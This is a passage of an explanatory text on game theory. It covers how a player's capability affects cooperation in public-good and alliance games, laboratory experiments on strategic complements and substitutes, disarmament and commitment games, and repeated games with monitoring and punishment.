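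Player i's marginal benefit from the good is 1/√G and its marginal cost is 1/θ_i, so it contributes until the total G reaches θ_i². Each unit its partner contributes replaces exactly one of player i's own, until the partner provides θ_i² alone and player i contributes nothing.

When both capabilities are 1, both players want a total of 1, and any division of that unit between them is an equilibrium. If player 1's capability, θ_1, rises to 2, player 1 wants a total of 4 while player 2 still wants only 1, so player 1 provides all 4.

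| θ_1 (with θ_2 = 1) | Contributions of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs of players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 and 0 | 1.1 and 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 and 0 | 2 and 4 |

Doubling player 1's capability makes it contribute eight times as much. Player 1 gains 0.5 from this, while player 2, whose capability hasn't changed, gains 2.5.

A small advantage is enough to shift the whole burden. At θ_1 = 1.1, player 1 earns less than it did at the equal split, and it remains worse off until θ_1 exceeds 1.5. Under strategic complements, positive spillovers ruled this out because the partner's cooperation couldn't fall. Spillovers are positive here too, but player 2 stops contributing. (If player 1 had been providing the whole unit from the start, it would have earned only 1, and any rise in its capability would have helped it.)

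Player 2 may even prefer to stay less capable. If θ_2 also rises to 2 and the players split the 4 units equally, each earns 3, which is 1 more than before for player 1 and 1 less for player 2.

The players also provide too little. With capabilities of 2 and 1, their joint payoff would be highest if player 1 provided 16 and player 2 provided nothing, which would raise it from 6 to 8. But player 2 would earn all 8, so player 1 would agree only if player 2 compensated it.

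### Large and small allies

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why larger members of NATO tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence than smaller ones. If the alliance deters an attack on any member, all of them benefit, so deterrence is a public good. In the paper, a "larger" nation is one that places a higher absolute value on deterrence. This is equivalent to greater capability in the example. Multiplying player i's payoff by θ_i doesn't change its choices, and it gives 2θ_i√G − g_i, the payoff of a player with ordinary costs who values the good θ_i times as much.

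In the simplest case, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis can buy defence at the same price. Once they are allies, the defence Big Atlantis buys for itself also protects Little Atlantis. This is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so it buys none.

This extreme result assumes that what a nation has already spent on defence doesn't affect how much it will pay for more. Without that assumption, both nations may contribute, but the larger one still bears a disproportionate share. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, with the same tastes and income per person. If Big Atlantis provided twice as much defence, another unit would be worth twice as much to it as to Little Atlantis, at the same cost. Either Big Atlantis would want to buy more or Little Atlantis would want to buy less.

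Olson and Zeckhauser identify one exception. A nation that receives free defence from its allies can spend the money it saves on other things. If it wants defence so badly that it spends all of that money on more defence, it doesn't cut its own effort, and the allies' contributions are no longer substitutes. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that this can happen in all-out war. Britain maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilised.

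Their figures for 1964 fit the theory loosely. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest of the fourteen economies, spent 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence is about 0.49 across the fourteen, where 1 means the rankings agree exactly. Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa at the time, is the main exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. Without Portugal, the correlation is about 0.73. Defence budgets also pay for things that the allies don't share, so they are an imperfect measure of contributions to an alliance.

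### Reversing one player's order

Reversing the order on player 2's contributions makes the two-player public good supermodular, as it did for two firms' outputs. Let h_2 = −g_2, so that a higher h_2 means a smaller contribution. For either player,

∂²u_i/∂g_1∂g_2 = −1/(2G^1.5),

which is negative. Replacing g_2 with h_2 changes the sign, so g_1 and h_2 are strategic complements.

Player 1's payoff also has increasing differences in g_1 and θ_1, because ∂²u_1/∂g_1∂θ_1 = 1/θ_1² > 0. Player 2's payoff doesn't contain θ_1. The equilibrium theorem then implies that g_1 and h_2 weakly increase with θ_1, so player 1 cooperates more and player 2 less.

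When both capabilities are 1, player 1 provides the whole unit in the largest equilibrium under the reversed order, and player 2 provides it in the smallest. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, since whoever provides the unit earns 1 and the other earns 2. When θ_1 = 2, the two equilibria coincide, with player 1 providing 4 and player 2 providing nothing.

The theorem does not determine how equilibria change when both players become more capable. A higher θ_1 raises equilibria in the reversed order and a higher θ_2 lowers them, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger.

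The theorem also does not determine whether the total rises or falls, because one contribution rises and the other falls. Suppose player 1 can contribute 0 or 1 to the same good, player 2 can contribute 0 or 3, and θ_2 = 1.2. At θ_1 = 1, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 contributes 3 and player 1 contributes nothing, with payoffs of 3.46 for player 1 and 0.96 for player 2. Contributing 1 would add only 0.54 to player 1's benefit, at a cost of 1.

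When θ_1 rises to 2, that unit costs player 1 only 0.5, so player 1 contributes it. Player 2's three units now add 2 to player 2's benefit at a cost of 2.5, so player 2 stops contributing. Player 1 still prefers to provide its unit after player 2 stops. Player 1's greater capability therefore leads it to cooperate more, but the total amount of the good falls from 3 to 1 and player 1's payoff falls from 3.46 to 1.5.

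### Three or more players

Reversing orders fails when three players share one good, because at least two of them must have their strategies ordered in the same direction, and those two are still substitutes for each other. The method works for more than two players only in special cases, such as when the players divide into two groups and nobody's contribution affects the incentives of others in the same group.

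A third player may respond in the opposite direction from the second. Suppose player 3 shares the good in the last example and can provide one unit at a cost of 0.7. While player 2 provides 3 units, another unit is worth only 0.54 to player 3, so it contributes nothing. Once player 1 starts contributing and player 2 stops, the unit is worth 0.83, so player 3 provides it. Player 1's greater capability has therefore made player 2 cooperate less and player 3 cooperate more.

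Acemoglu and Jensen (2013), in *Aggregate comparative statics*, recover part of the two-player result for *aggregative games*, in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and an aggregate of everyone's actions, such as their sum. The public good game is one example. They start with a possible total and ask what each player could be contributing, as a best reply, if that were the total. The total is an equilibrium if those contributions add up to it. With capabilities of 2 and 1, a total of 1 fails because player 1 would want to add more. At a total of 4, player 2 can only be contributing 0, so player 1 must be providing all 4.

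They prove that if actions in such a game are substitutes, a change that raises one player's marginal payoff raises that player's action and lowers the combined action of the others. As in supermodular games, the result holds for the extreme equilibria when there are several, and it doesn't require smooth or single-peaked payoffs. It applies to a rise in capability that makes contributing easier. In the three-player example, the others' combined contribution falls from 3 to 1, as the theorem implies, even though player 3's own contribution rises. Adding a new player also reduces the existing players' combined contribution.

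Acemoglu and Jensen use different assumptions to show that the total also rises when any group of players has more reason to contribute, so their result can cover several players becoming more capable at once. Payoffs must be smooth and concave in a player's own action, and a technical condition called *local solvability* must hold. The total could fall in the example because the fixed sizes violate these assumptions.

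Vives and Vravosinos show that an aggregative game in which players' actions are summed has only one equilibrium if each player's best reply falls as the others' total rises, but by less than one unit for each unit the others add. In the public good example, best replies fall by exactly one unit, which is why players with equal capabilities could divide the work in any way. Acemoglu and Jensen note that results for substitutes need much more restrictive assumptions outside aggregative games.

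### How people respond to complements and substitutes

Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people cooperate more when their actions are complements. The theorems about capability depend on how people respond to one another's cooperation, which these experiments test. The experiments don't test the effect of capability itself, because the two players in each pair had the same payoff formula.

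*Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Suetens, 2009) reports an experiment with 110 students at Tilburg University in 55 fixed pairs. Each student chose a number between 0 and 28 in each of 30 rounds, knowing how many rounds there would be. In the single-round equilibrium, both players choose 14 and earn 27.71 points each. Their joint payoff is highest when both choose 25.5, which earns them 41.94 each. A player could earn 60.14 by exploiting a fully cooperative partner. These three payoffs were the same under complements and substitutes. About half the pairs had the scale reversed, with 2.5 as the cooperative choice, which made no significant difference. For each unit a partner added, a player's best reply rose by 0.3 under complements and fell by 0.3 under substitutes.

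Potters and Suetens measured cooperation on a scale where 0 is the single-round equilibrium and 1 is the joint maximum:

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, all rounds | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| All pairs, first round | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Pairs that reached lasting full cooperation | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Other pairs | −0.08 | 0.20 |

The first-round difference is not statistically significant, so most of the gap came from how players reacted to each other. Eleven pairs in each group reached full cooperation and kept it up until the last few rounds. They took an average of 14 rounds to reach it under substitutes and 7 under complements. The two groups differed more among the pairs that never reached full cooperation.

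Potters and Suetens attribute this to pairs in which one player tries to cooperate and the other maximises its own payoff. The best reply to the cooperative choice of 25.5 is 17.4 under complements and 10.6 under substitutes. The same pair would therefore score about 0.65 under complements and 0.35 under substitutes.

Under substitutes, a player's best reply to a more cooperative partner is to cut back, but on average players moved in the same direction as their partners, by 0.14 for each unit. Under complements they moved by about 0.31. Potters and Suetens attribute this departure from best replies to reciprocity, which produces a kind of complementarity that isn't in the payoffs. A model in which players care only about the payoffs on the screen would therefore overstate how much people cut back when a partner does more.

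#### When nobody knows which round is the last

Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, used the same payoffs with 160 students in ten sessions, five for each kind of game. After every round, the pair had a 90 per cent chance of playing another, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. Each student played at least 20 matches, changing partners after each one.

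Average choices were almost the same, at 19.09 under substitutes and 18.70 under complements. The averages hide two opposing differences:

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative choices (25 to 26) | almost 30% | about 15% |
| Fully cooperative choices, last ten matches | about 40% | about 25% |
| Average of all other choices | 16.65 | 17.59 |

More players cooperated fully under substitutes than under complements, but the rest tended to choose lower numbers. The difference in the bottom row isn't statistically significant by itself, but the evidence for the mechanism behind it is better. Under complements, players making these less cooperative choices raised their number by 0.78 for each unit their partner had added, compared with 0.58 under substitutes.

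By the end of the experiment, about a quarter of players under substitutes opened a new match with full cooperation, compared with about 5 per cent under complements. Mermer and colleagues think this is because full cooperation was less risky under substitutes. A player who cooperates fully and is exploited earns 10.71 under substitutes but only 5.89 under complements. However, Potters and Suetens show that this difference results from designing the experiment so that the other payoffs are equal, so the experiment doesn't establish that cooperation is generally safer when actions are substitutes.

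The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), emphasizes timing. Players begin a match more cooperatively under substitutes, but the difference doesn't last, because under complements they are more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative move.

This may also explain why the earlier experiment gave a different result. With one partner for 30 rounds, players could build up cooperation gradually and lost little by starting cautiously. Mermer and colleagues suggest that in short matches of unknown length, full cooperation depends more on somebody taking the risk in the first round. *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion* (Embrey, Mengel and Peeters, 2018) reports results consistent with this. When players had to commit to a strategy for a whole repeated game, they cooperated more under substitutes than under complements.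 Letting them revise their strategies made no difference under substitutes but increased cooperation under complements, which then had the higher level of cooperation.

A later experiment comes closer to separating complementarity from risk. In *Optimization Incentives in Dilemma Games with Strategic Complementarity* (Potters and Suetens, 2020), 74 participants in Copenhagen played 30 rounds with a fixed partner, and actions were strategic complements in every version of the game. For each unit a partner added, a player's best reply rose by 0.2 in one version and 0.6 in another. A full cooperator whose partner exploited it earned almost the same in both, 59.0 and 60.1, and the reward for exploiting a full cooperator was identical. Players cooperated more when the slope was 0.6. That version also penalised departures from the best reply four times as heavily, but a third version with the same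 penalty and a slope of 0.2 produced no increase in cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because the third version also made exploitation more rewarding and being exploited much more costly.

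## Capability as a larger set of possible actions

So far, a more capable player has got more out of the same actions. A player can also become more capable by gaining new actions. For example, someone who learns to read a partner's code can fix errors in it or plant them. The payoffs from the old actions stay the same, so here θ_i is fixed and the set of available actions grows.

Having more options can't make a player worse off if its partner's behaviour doesn't change, because the player can ignore the new ones. But the new options may lead the player to cooperate either more or less, and its partner may respond to them.

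### Where the new options lie

Milgrom and Shannon's theorem allows the set of available actions to change, provided the new set is at least as high as the old one in the strong set order. Sarver's *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (2021) gives an equivalent condition for when each action is a single number: if an action in the old set is higher than one in the new set, each set must contain both. A player who becomes more capable keeps its old actions, so for the theorem to apply, every action it gains must be higher than every action it already had.

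If a player can choose 0.3 or 0.5, gaining 1 as a third option meets this condition. Gaining both 0 and 1 doesn't, because 0 is lower than 0.3, the player's lowest original option. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a player who gains new ways both to help and to harm.

In the joint project, such a player can end up contributing more or less than before. With θ_i = 0.5 and a partner who contributes nothing, its best choice falls from 0.3 to 0. With θ_i = 2 and a fully cooperative partner, its best choice rises from 0.5 to 1. Its payoff rises in both cases, from −0.015 to 0 in the first and from 0.575 to 0.9 in the second.

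Adding an intermediate action can also reduce cooperation. With θ_i = 1 and a fully cooperative partner, a player who can choose only 0 or 1 chooses 1 and gets 0.2. If 0.5 becomes available, the player switches to it and gets 0.225. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) also uses a looser comparison, the *weak set order*. It requires only that for each action in the old set, the new set contains one at least as high, and that for each action in the new set, the old set contains one at least as low. Adding 0.5 to {0, 1} meets both conditions, so a rise in the weak set order doesn't guarantee that the best choice rises. Going from {0.3, 0.5} to {0, 0.3, 0.5, 1} fails even this looser comparison.

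When cooperation has several parts, a new plan needn't be higher than every old one. Suppose a player could only work or do nothing, and then learns to disclose its data. Disclosure alone isn't higher than effort alone, but the set has still risen in the strong set order, because their join (both) is in the new set and their meet (neither) was in the old one. The payoff must also be quasisupermodular. In the earlier table, where effort and disclosure were substitutes, a player with low capability got 1 from effort, 2 from disclosure and −1 from both. That player stops working once it can disclose, but it would do both if both were worth 4.

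The theorem doesn't apply if the player has time for only one of the two, as with the single free hour earlier. Che and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where two plans have several lowest plans above them both instead of a single join. Their extension still requires at least one plan above both, so it doesn't cover this case.

### When the partner responds

In a supermodular game, if player 1's set of actions rises in the strong set order, its best replies rise, and so do the largest and smallest equilibria. With positive spillovers, player 1 can't lose from this, because its partner cooperates at least as much as before and player 1 can still choose its old action. However, a new option can hurt player 1 if it makes the partner cooperate less.

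*Mixed Capability Games* (Jia, Rinard and Yang, 2022) provides a framework for studying this. Each player has a series of action sets, each containing the one before, and a player with capability k may use the set numbered k. The *capability transfer function* f maps the capabilities of all the players to the set of payoff combinations they can receive in equilibrium. It gives a set because a game can have several equilibria.

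In their two-player example, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |

At capability 1, player 1 can play only row 1. Player 2 then prefers column 1, so f(1, 1) = {(1, 2)}. At capability 2, player 1 can also play row 2, which gives it 1 more than row 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and switches to column 2, so f(2, 1) = {(0, 2)}. Gaining an option has therefore reduced player 1's payoff from 1 to 0.

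One could read row 1 as honest dealing and row 2 as cheating, with column 1 as trust and column 2 as caution. The game is supermodular if honesty and trust are the higher actions, because player 2 gains from trusting only if player 1 is honest, and player 1 loses the same amount by being honest whether player 2 is trusting or cautious. Player 1's new action, cheating, is lower than its old one, honesty, so its set of possible actions has fallen in the strong set order, and the theory correctly predicts that both players' actions fall.

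Player 1 would avoid the loss if it could commit to its action before player 2 chose. It could announce row 1, player 2 would reply with column 1, and player 1 would get 1. More generally, a leader who gains new options can still announce its old action, so it gets at least its old payoff as long as the others respond to that announcement as they did before. This is why, as Jia and colleagues note, the capability transfer function never falls for the leader as its own capability rises.

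The announcement must be binding, because once player 2 has chosen column 1, player 1 would rather play row 2 and get 2. Player 1 has no such protection as the follower, because if player 2 commits first, it chooses column 2 when row 2 is available to player 1, and player 1 again gets 0.

### Capability as program length

In a *congestion game*, players choose resources, such as roads, and the payoff from each depends on how many players use it. *On the Impact of Player Capability on Congestion Games* (Yang, Jia and Rinard, 2022) represents each strategy as a program in a small language designed for the game. A player's capability is the length of the longest program it can use, so a more capable player can follow more complicated plans. All players in a game have the same capability. These games don't rank actions by how cooperative they are, so the results are about the players' total payoff.

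In their road network, the players all travel from the same start to the same destination and want as little delay as possible. Every junction after the start has a default exit, and a longer program lets a player depart from the defaults more often. In their Gold and Mines game, gold sites, which benefit a player, and mines, which harm it, lie along parallel lines. A player moves from left to right, collecting whatever is on its current line, and a longer program lets it switch lines more often.

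Yang and colleagues define four properties and find when each holds for every possible layout. For the road network, they assume delay depends on traffic in the same way on every road.

| Property | Total payoff in equilibrium | Road network | Gold and Mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-positive | Never falls as capability rises | Only if traffic doesn't affect delay | Only if sharing a site doesn't affect its payoff to each player |
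| Max-capability-preferred | At full capability, is at least as high as at any lower level | Only if traffic doesn't affect delay | Only if a gold site's total payoff is highest when all players share it |
| Capability-negative | Never rises as capability rises | Only if there is never any delay | Never |
| Min-capability-preferred | At the lowest capability, is at least as high as at any higher level | Only if there is never any delay | Never |

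If there are several equilibria, the properties compare the worst equilibrium at one level of capability with the best at another, so they hold whichever equilibria the players reach.

One of their constructions shows how allowing more complicated routes can make everyone slower. Two players share a network in which each road causes a delay of 1 if one player uses it and 2 if both do. At the lowest capability, the players can choose between two separate routes of nine roads each. They take one each, and each has a delay of 9. With one more turn, a player can cross from one route to the other and use only five roads. This is faster whatever the other player does, so both take the shortcut, share all five roads and have a delay of 10. If one of them went back to its old route, it would share two roads with the other and have a delay of 11.

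#### Gold and mines

Yang and colleagues calculate the total payoff exactly for two players and two lines, with M mines and M + 1 gold sites on each line, arranged alternately. A gold site is worth 1 to a player who has it alone and ρ to each player if they share it, where ρ is less than a half. A mine is worth μ, which is negative, to anyone who hits it. Capability b is the number of segments in a player's path, so a player with b = 1 stays on one line. If μ is between −2 + ρ and −ρ, every equilibrium at a given capability has the same total payoff:

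(2M + 1)(1 + μ) + 2(1 − ρ) + (2ρ − μ − 1)b for b up to 2M + 1,

and (4M + 4)ρ for any higher b.

One more segment for each player therefore raises the total if 2ρ − μ − 1 is positive and lowers it if negative. Avoiding a mine adds −μ. Reaching a gold site that the other player already has adds 2ρ − 1, because the site's total payoff changes from 1 to 2ρ.

With M = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the total payoff is:

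| Payoff from a mine (μ) | 2ρ − μ − 1 | 1 segment | 21 segments | 22 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.3 | 4 | 10 | 8.8 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 16 | 10 | 8.8 |

Capability helps when mines are very harmful, because avoiding them hurts nobody. When mines do little harm, the loss from competing for gold is larger than the gain from avoiding mines. The last step, from 21 to 22 segments, always lowers the total because the players have no mines left to avoid and can only take more of each other's gold.

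With one segment each, the players earn as much as a central planner could achieve for them. With 22 segments, they could earn 22 in total by dividing the gold between them, but in equilibrium they earn only 8.8. Greater capability thus raises the gain from cooperating even when it lowers what the players earn.

#### When only one player improves

Jia and colleagues let the two players' capabilities differ. They remove the last gold site from each line and assume that ρ < −μ < 1. As a player gains segments, it alternately avoids another mine and reaches another gold site, until it can collect all the gold and avoid all the mines. Avoiding a mine gains it −μ and doesn't affect its opponent. Reaching a gold site gains it ρ and costs its opponent 1 − ρ, because the opponent had that site to itself. (Their summary mentions the opponent's loss without this distinction, but their formula includes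 it only for gold.)

Two extra segments for one player, or one for each, therefore change the total by 2ρ − μ − 1, the same expression as before. With ρ = 0.2 and μ = −0.3, a player who gains two segments earns 0.5 more and its opponent earns 0.8 less. (The game has two types of equilibrium, which differ in the lines the players start on, and these figures compare equilibria of the same type.)

Each player here benefits from its own capability, whatever the other's capability is, unlike player 1 in the two-by-two example. But if both gain two segments, each is 0.3 worse off. If the players could choose their capabilities, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, and both would benefit from an agreement to limit their capabilities.

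### Gaining by giving up options

A player gains by giving up an option if its partner's response is worth more to it than the option was. In the two-by-two example, if player 1 gave up row 2, player 2 would return to column 1 and player 1's payoff would rise from 0 to 1.

Giving up low levels of cooperation can also help a player in the joint project. With θ_1 = θ_2 = 1, both players choose 0.4 in equilibrium and get 0.08. Suppose player 1 first removes its option to choose any level below 0.6. It then chooses 0.6, and player 2 replies with 0.5. Player 1 gets 0.09 and player 2 gets 0.125. Player 1 would then like to cut back to 0.45, but if it could, player 2 wouldn't have chosen 0.5. A minimum above 0.8 would leave player 1 worse off than in the original equilibrium, because its extra effort would outweigh the benefit of player 2's response.

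A more capable player has more to gain from giving up low levels of cooperation. With θ_1 = 1.5, player 1 raises its payoff from 0.2592 in equilibrium to 0.325 by giving up every level below full cooperation, because player 2 then raises its level from 0.56 to 0.7. Player 1's best minimum is higher than before because it now gains more from each unit of player 2's cooperation.

Strategic substitutes reverse this. In the public good example with θ_1 = 1.1 and θ_2 = 1, player 1 provides all of the good and gets a payoff of 1.1, while player 2 gets 2.2. If player 1 gave up its ability to contribute, player 2 would provide one unit, and player 1 would get 2. The more capable player would gain by losing the ability to cooperate, and the total amount of the good would fall from 1.21 to 1.

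#### When both must give something up

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player doesn't benefit from being the only one to give up defection. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. *Changing the Game* (2026) considers an outside designer who removes defection for both players, leaving only joint cooperation. But Deng and Conitzer (2017) point out in *Disarmament Games* that if only one player removes defection, the other prefers to keep it and earn 4. The first player expects this, so it keeps defection too.

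Deng and Conitzer show that an extra action can solve the problem. They add a "painful" action, which gives both players 0.5 if one uses it against a defector. It is worse than defection for whoever uses it, so joint defection is still the only equilibrium. The players then take turns removing actions. The row player removes defection but keeps the painful action. If the column player keeps defection and uses it, the row player uses the painful action and the column player gets only 0.5. The column player therefore removes defection too, which makes cooperation the best action for both, and each gets 3.

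In general, a sequence of removals can be an equilibrium if, at every step, the player whose turn it is can't guarantee itself more by stopping than it will get at the end. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma fails this test because a player facing someone who can only cooperate can guarantee itself 4 by defecting. A player who wants to disarm may therefore need to keep some way to punish the other until the other has disarmed.

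The ordinary prisoner's dilemma can still end in something close to cooperation if the players can disarm gradually. In Deng and Conitzer's procedure, they take turns lowering the maximum probability with which they can defect. After each step, a random draw decides whether they stop and play. With these payoffs, a player loses one-third as much by lowering its own maximum as it gains when its partner lowers its maximum by the same amount. If the chance of stopping is one-third, for example, each step can cut a player's maximum by up to half, and both players still prefer to continue. As the chance of stopping approaches zero, their expected payoffs approach 3.

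#### What makes it credible

Giving up an option changes the partner's behaviour only if the partner knows about it and believes it. Destroying the means to act may convince the partner, but a promise not to act leaves the option available. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. Courts can then enforce the promise, or breaking it can damage the player's reputation. A player may also make its promise conditional on the other player making one.

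They look for promises that leave every player at least as well off and make someone better off, without assuming that the players will reach a particular equilibrium. Giving up row 2 in the two-by-two example qualifies. The argument assumes only that players avoid actions that are worse whatever the others do, and expect others to do the same. Finding such promises can be difficult in large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even if only one of two players gives anything up. Checking whether a particular promise qualifies is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general method.

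In the two-by-two example, a player who broke its promise while player 2 played column 1 would get 2 instead of 1, so the expected penalty must exceed 1. If the player escapes discovery with probability c, the penalty itself must exceed 1/(1 − c), which is 1 if discovery is certain and 10 if the player escapes nine times out of ten. Skill at concealment thus makes a player's promises harder to believe, even if the player would gain from being believed.

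A player may also be able to recover what it gave up. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) examines this in a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players can earn more points by disbanding their military units earlier. If everyone waits until the final winter to disband, nobody has time to rebuild, but the players earn few points. If they disband earlier, one player could rebuild and seize the others' undefended territory, so early disarmament is an equilibrium only if the others can coordinate to punish whoever rebuilds.

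A player may also be unable to give up a harmful action without losing a useful one. In *Disarmament Games With Resource*, players give up resources instead of individual actions, and losing a resource rules out every action that uses it. If a player's actions were {0, 0.3, 0.5, 1} and both 0 and 1 depended on the same skill, giving up that skill would leave it with 0.3 and 0.5. With θ_i = 2 and a fully cooperative partner, its payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.575, so giving up the skill to reassure its partner would be worthwhile only if the partner would otherwise cooperate much less.

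## Repeated interaction: patience, monitoring and memory

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the players expect to meet again, each can respond later to what the other does now, which may give both a reason to cooperate even though they can still defect. A player's capability then affects both what it would gain by defecting now and what it would lose later.

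### The discount threshold

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to a payoff one round from now, relative to the same payoff today. A payoff two rounds from now has weight δ², and so on. The weight may reflect patience, the chance that there will be another round, or both.

Suppose each player uses a strategy called *grim trigger*: it cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on it always defects. With the usual payoffs T for defecting against a cooperator, R for joint cooperation and P for joint defection, a player who keeps cooperating gets

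R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T today and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, because a player can always guarantee itself P by defecting. No other strategy can therefore sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ.

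With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, where S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, the threshold is 0.5. Different capabilities move it in different directions:

| What capability improves | Payoff that changes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.5 |
| Joint work | R rises to 4 | 0.25 |
| Exploiting the partner | T rises to 6 | 0.6 |
| Life without the partner's cooperation | P rises to 2 | 0.67 |

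If a capability changes several payoffs at once, it makes cooperation relatively more attractive when the rise in R exceeds (1 − δ) times the rise in T plus δ times the rise in P. This is the earlier comparison between cooperation and its best alternative, except that the alternative is now to exploit the partner once and then go without cooperation. At δ = 0.9, a one-point rise in P reduces the relative appeal of cooperation nine times as much as a one-point rise in T. For patient players, a capability that helps a partner do better without cooperation therefore weakens its incentive to cooperate more than one that adds the same amount to its gain from cheating.

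Each player has its own threshold, and the players can sustain cooperation only if δ meets both. If only player 1's R rises to 4, its threshold falls to 0.25, but player 2's stays at 0.5, so they can't sustain cooperation at δ = 0.4. A harmful capability, however, can prevent cooperation even if only one player has it. At δ = 0.55, the players can sustain cooperation, but not if player 1's T rises to 6.

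Capability may also affect δ. Letting the players interact more often raises δ without changing their goals, as making them more patient would. Suppose they meet once a year and δ is 0.49, just too low for cooperation. If they become fast enough to meet every six months, with half as much at stake each time, the weight on the next meeting rises to √0.49, or 0.7, and they can sustain cooperation. This assumes that each player still learns what the other did before they meet again.

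### Monitoring and forgiveness

Now suppose that a defection comes to light with probability m and otherwise stays hidden. The punishment begins only if somebody discovers the defection, so the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + m(R − P)).

With the original payoffs, this is 1/(1 + m). It rises from 0.5 when discovery is certain to 0.67 when m is a half and 0.91 when m is one-tenth. Being better at concealing defections therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, even if every payoff stays the same. But if player 1 becomes better at catching defections, player 2 has more reason to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, suggest that AI may help with collective problems such as disarmament by improving monitoring and transparency.

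Monitoring can also produce false alarms. Suppose that in each round of joint cooperation there is a probability ε that both players wrongly conclude that somebody defected. The threshold for the original payoffs is then 1/(1 + m − 2ε). With m = 1 and ε = 0.05, it rises only slightly, to 0.53. But under grim trigger a false alarm eventually ends cooperation for good, which at δ = 0.9 lowers a player's discounted average payoff from 3 to 2.38.

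If the players instead defected for three rounds after an alarm and then went back to cooperating, the average would rise to 2.78. But shorter punishments deter less, so they require more patience. If there are no false alarms and every defection is discovered, three rounds of punishment are enough when δ is at least 0.54, and two rounds when it is at least 0.62. One round is never enough with these payoffs, because the gain from defecting equals the loss from one round of punishment and comes a round earlier.

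### What the players can sustain and what they choose

If players can sustain an outcome by threatening permanent defection at one level of δ or m, they can also sustain it at a higher level. *Folk theorems* describe how large the set of equilibria becomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that these theorems generally allow almost any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it would get if everyone else tried to minimize its payoff.

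This includes uncooperative outcomes. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ. Sufficiently patient players can also sustain an equilibrium where player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects every third round. Player 1 then averages about 3.67 and player 2 about 1.67, which player 2 accepts because it would get only 1 if cooperation ended. Greater patience and better monitoring add both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, so they don't determine which one the players choose.

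One can compare grim trigger with constant defection as in the stag hunt. If these are the only two strategies available and δ exceeds the threshold, each is the best reply to itself. Cooperation is then risk-dominant if

δ > (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

| Payoffs of both players | Cooperation is an equilibrium from | Cooperation is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| R = 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
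| T = 6 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| P = 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The payoff S, which doesn't appear in the first threshold, matters here because a player may end up cooperating alone. At δ = 0.55 with the original payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player needs to be about 82 per cent sure that its partner uses grim trigger before cooperating. At δ = 0.75, it needs to be only 33 per cent sure.

Small changes can also have large effects on groups. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players interact on a network and news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. In their experiments, as the parameters changed gradually, the largest set of players able to sustain cooperation jumped from everyone to no one. A modest improvement in one capability could therefore have no effect on such a group's cooperation or end it entirely.

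### Why repeated games are rarely supermodular

If the players can choose only between grim trigger and constant defection, the game is supermodular and the equilibrium theorem applies. But a repeated game has many more strategies, because a player's action can depend on what has happened so far. Even with two rounds, a strategy must specify a first action and a second action after each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. That makes five choices and 32 strategies. The natural order ranks one strategy above another if it is at least as cooperative in all five choices.

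In this order, a more cooperative partner can make a player *less* cooperative. Take the original payoffs and let both rounds count equally. Suppose player 2 cooperates in the first round, and in the second only if player 1 cooperated in the first. Player 1's best reply is to cooperate and then defect, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8, compared with 5 + 1 = 6 for defecting twice. If player 2 instead cooperates in both rounds no matter what, its strategy is higher in the order, but player 1 now does best by defecting twice, for a total of 10, because defecting in the first round no longer makes player 2 defect in the second.

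Echenique's *Extensive-Form Games and Strategic Complementarities* (2004) extends part of the theory to *subgame-perfect equilibria* of games with several stages. In these equilibria, the players' strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history. If the game has strategic complementarities, its subgame-perfect equilibria form a complete lattice, so there is a largest and a smallest. But Echenique finds that very few multi-stage games meet this condition.

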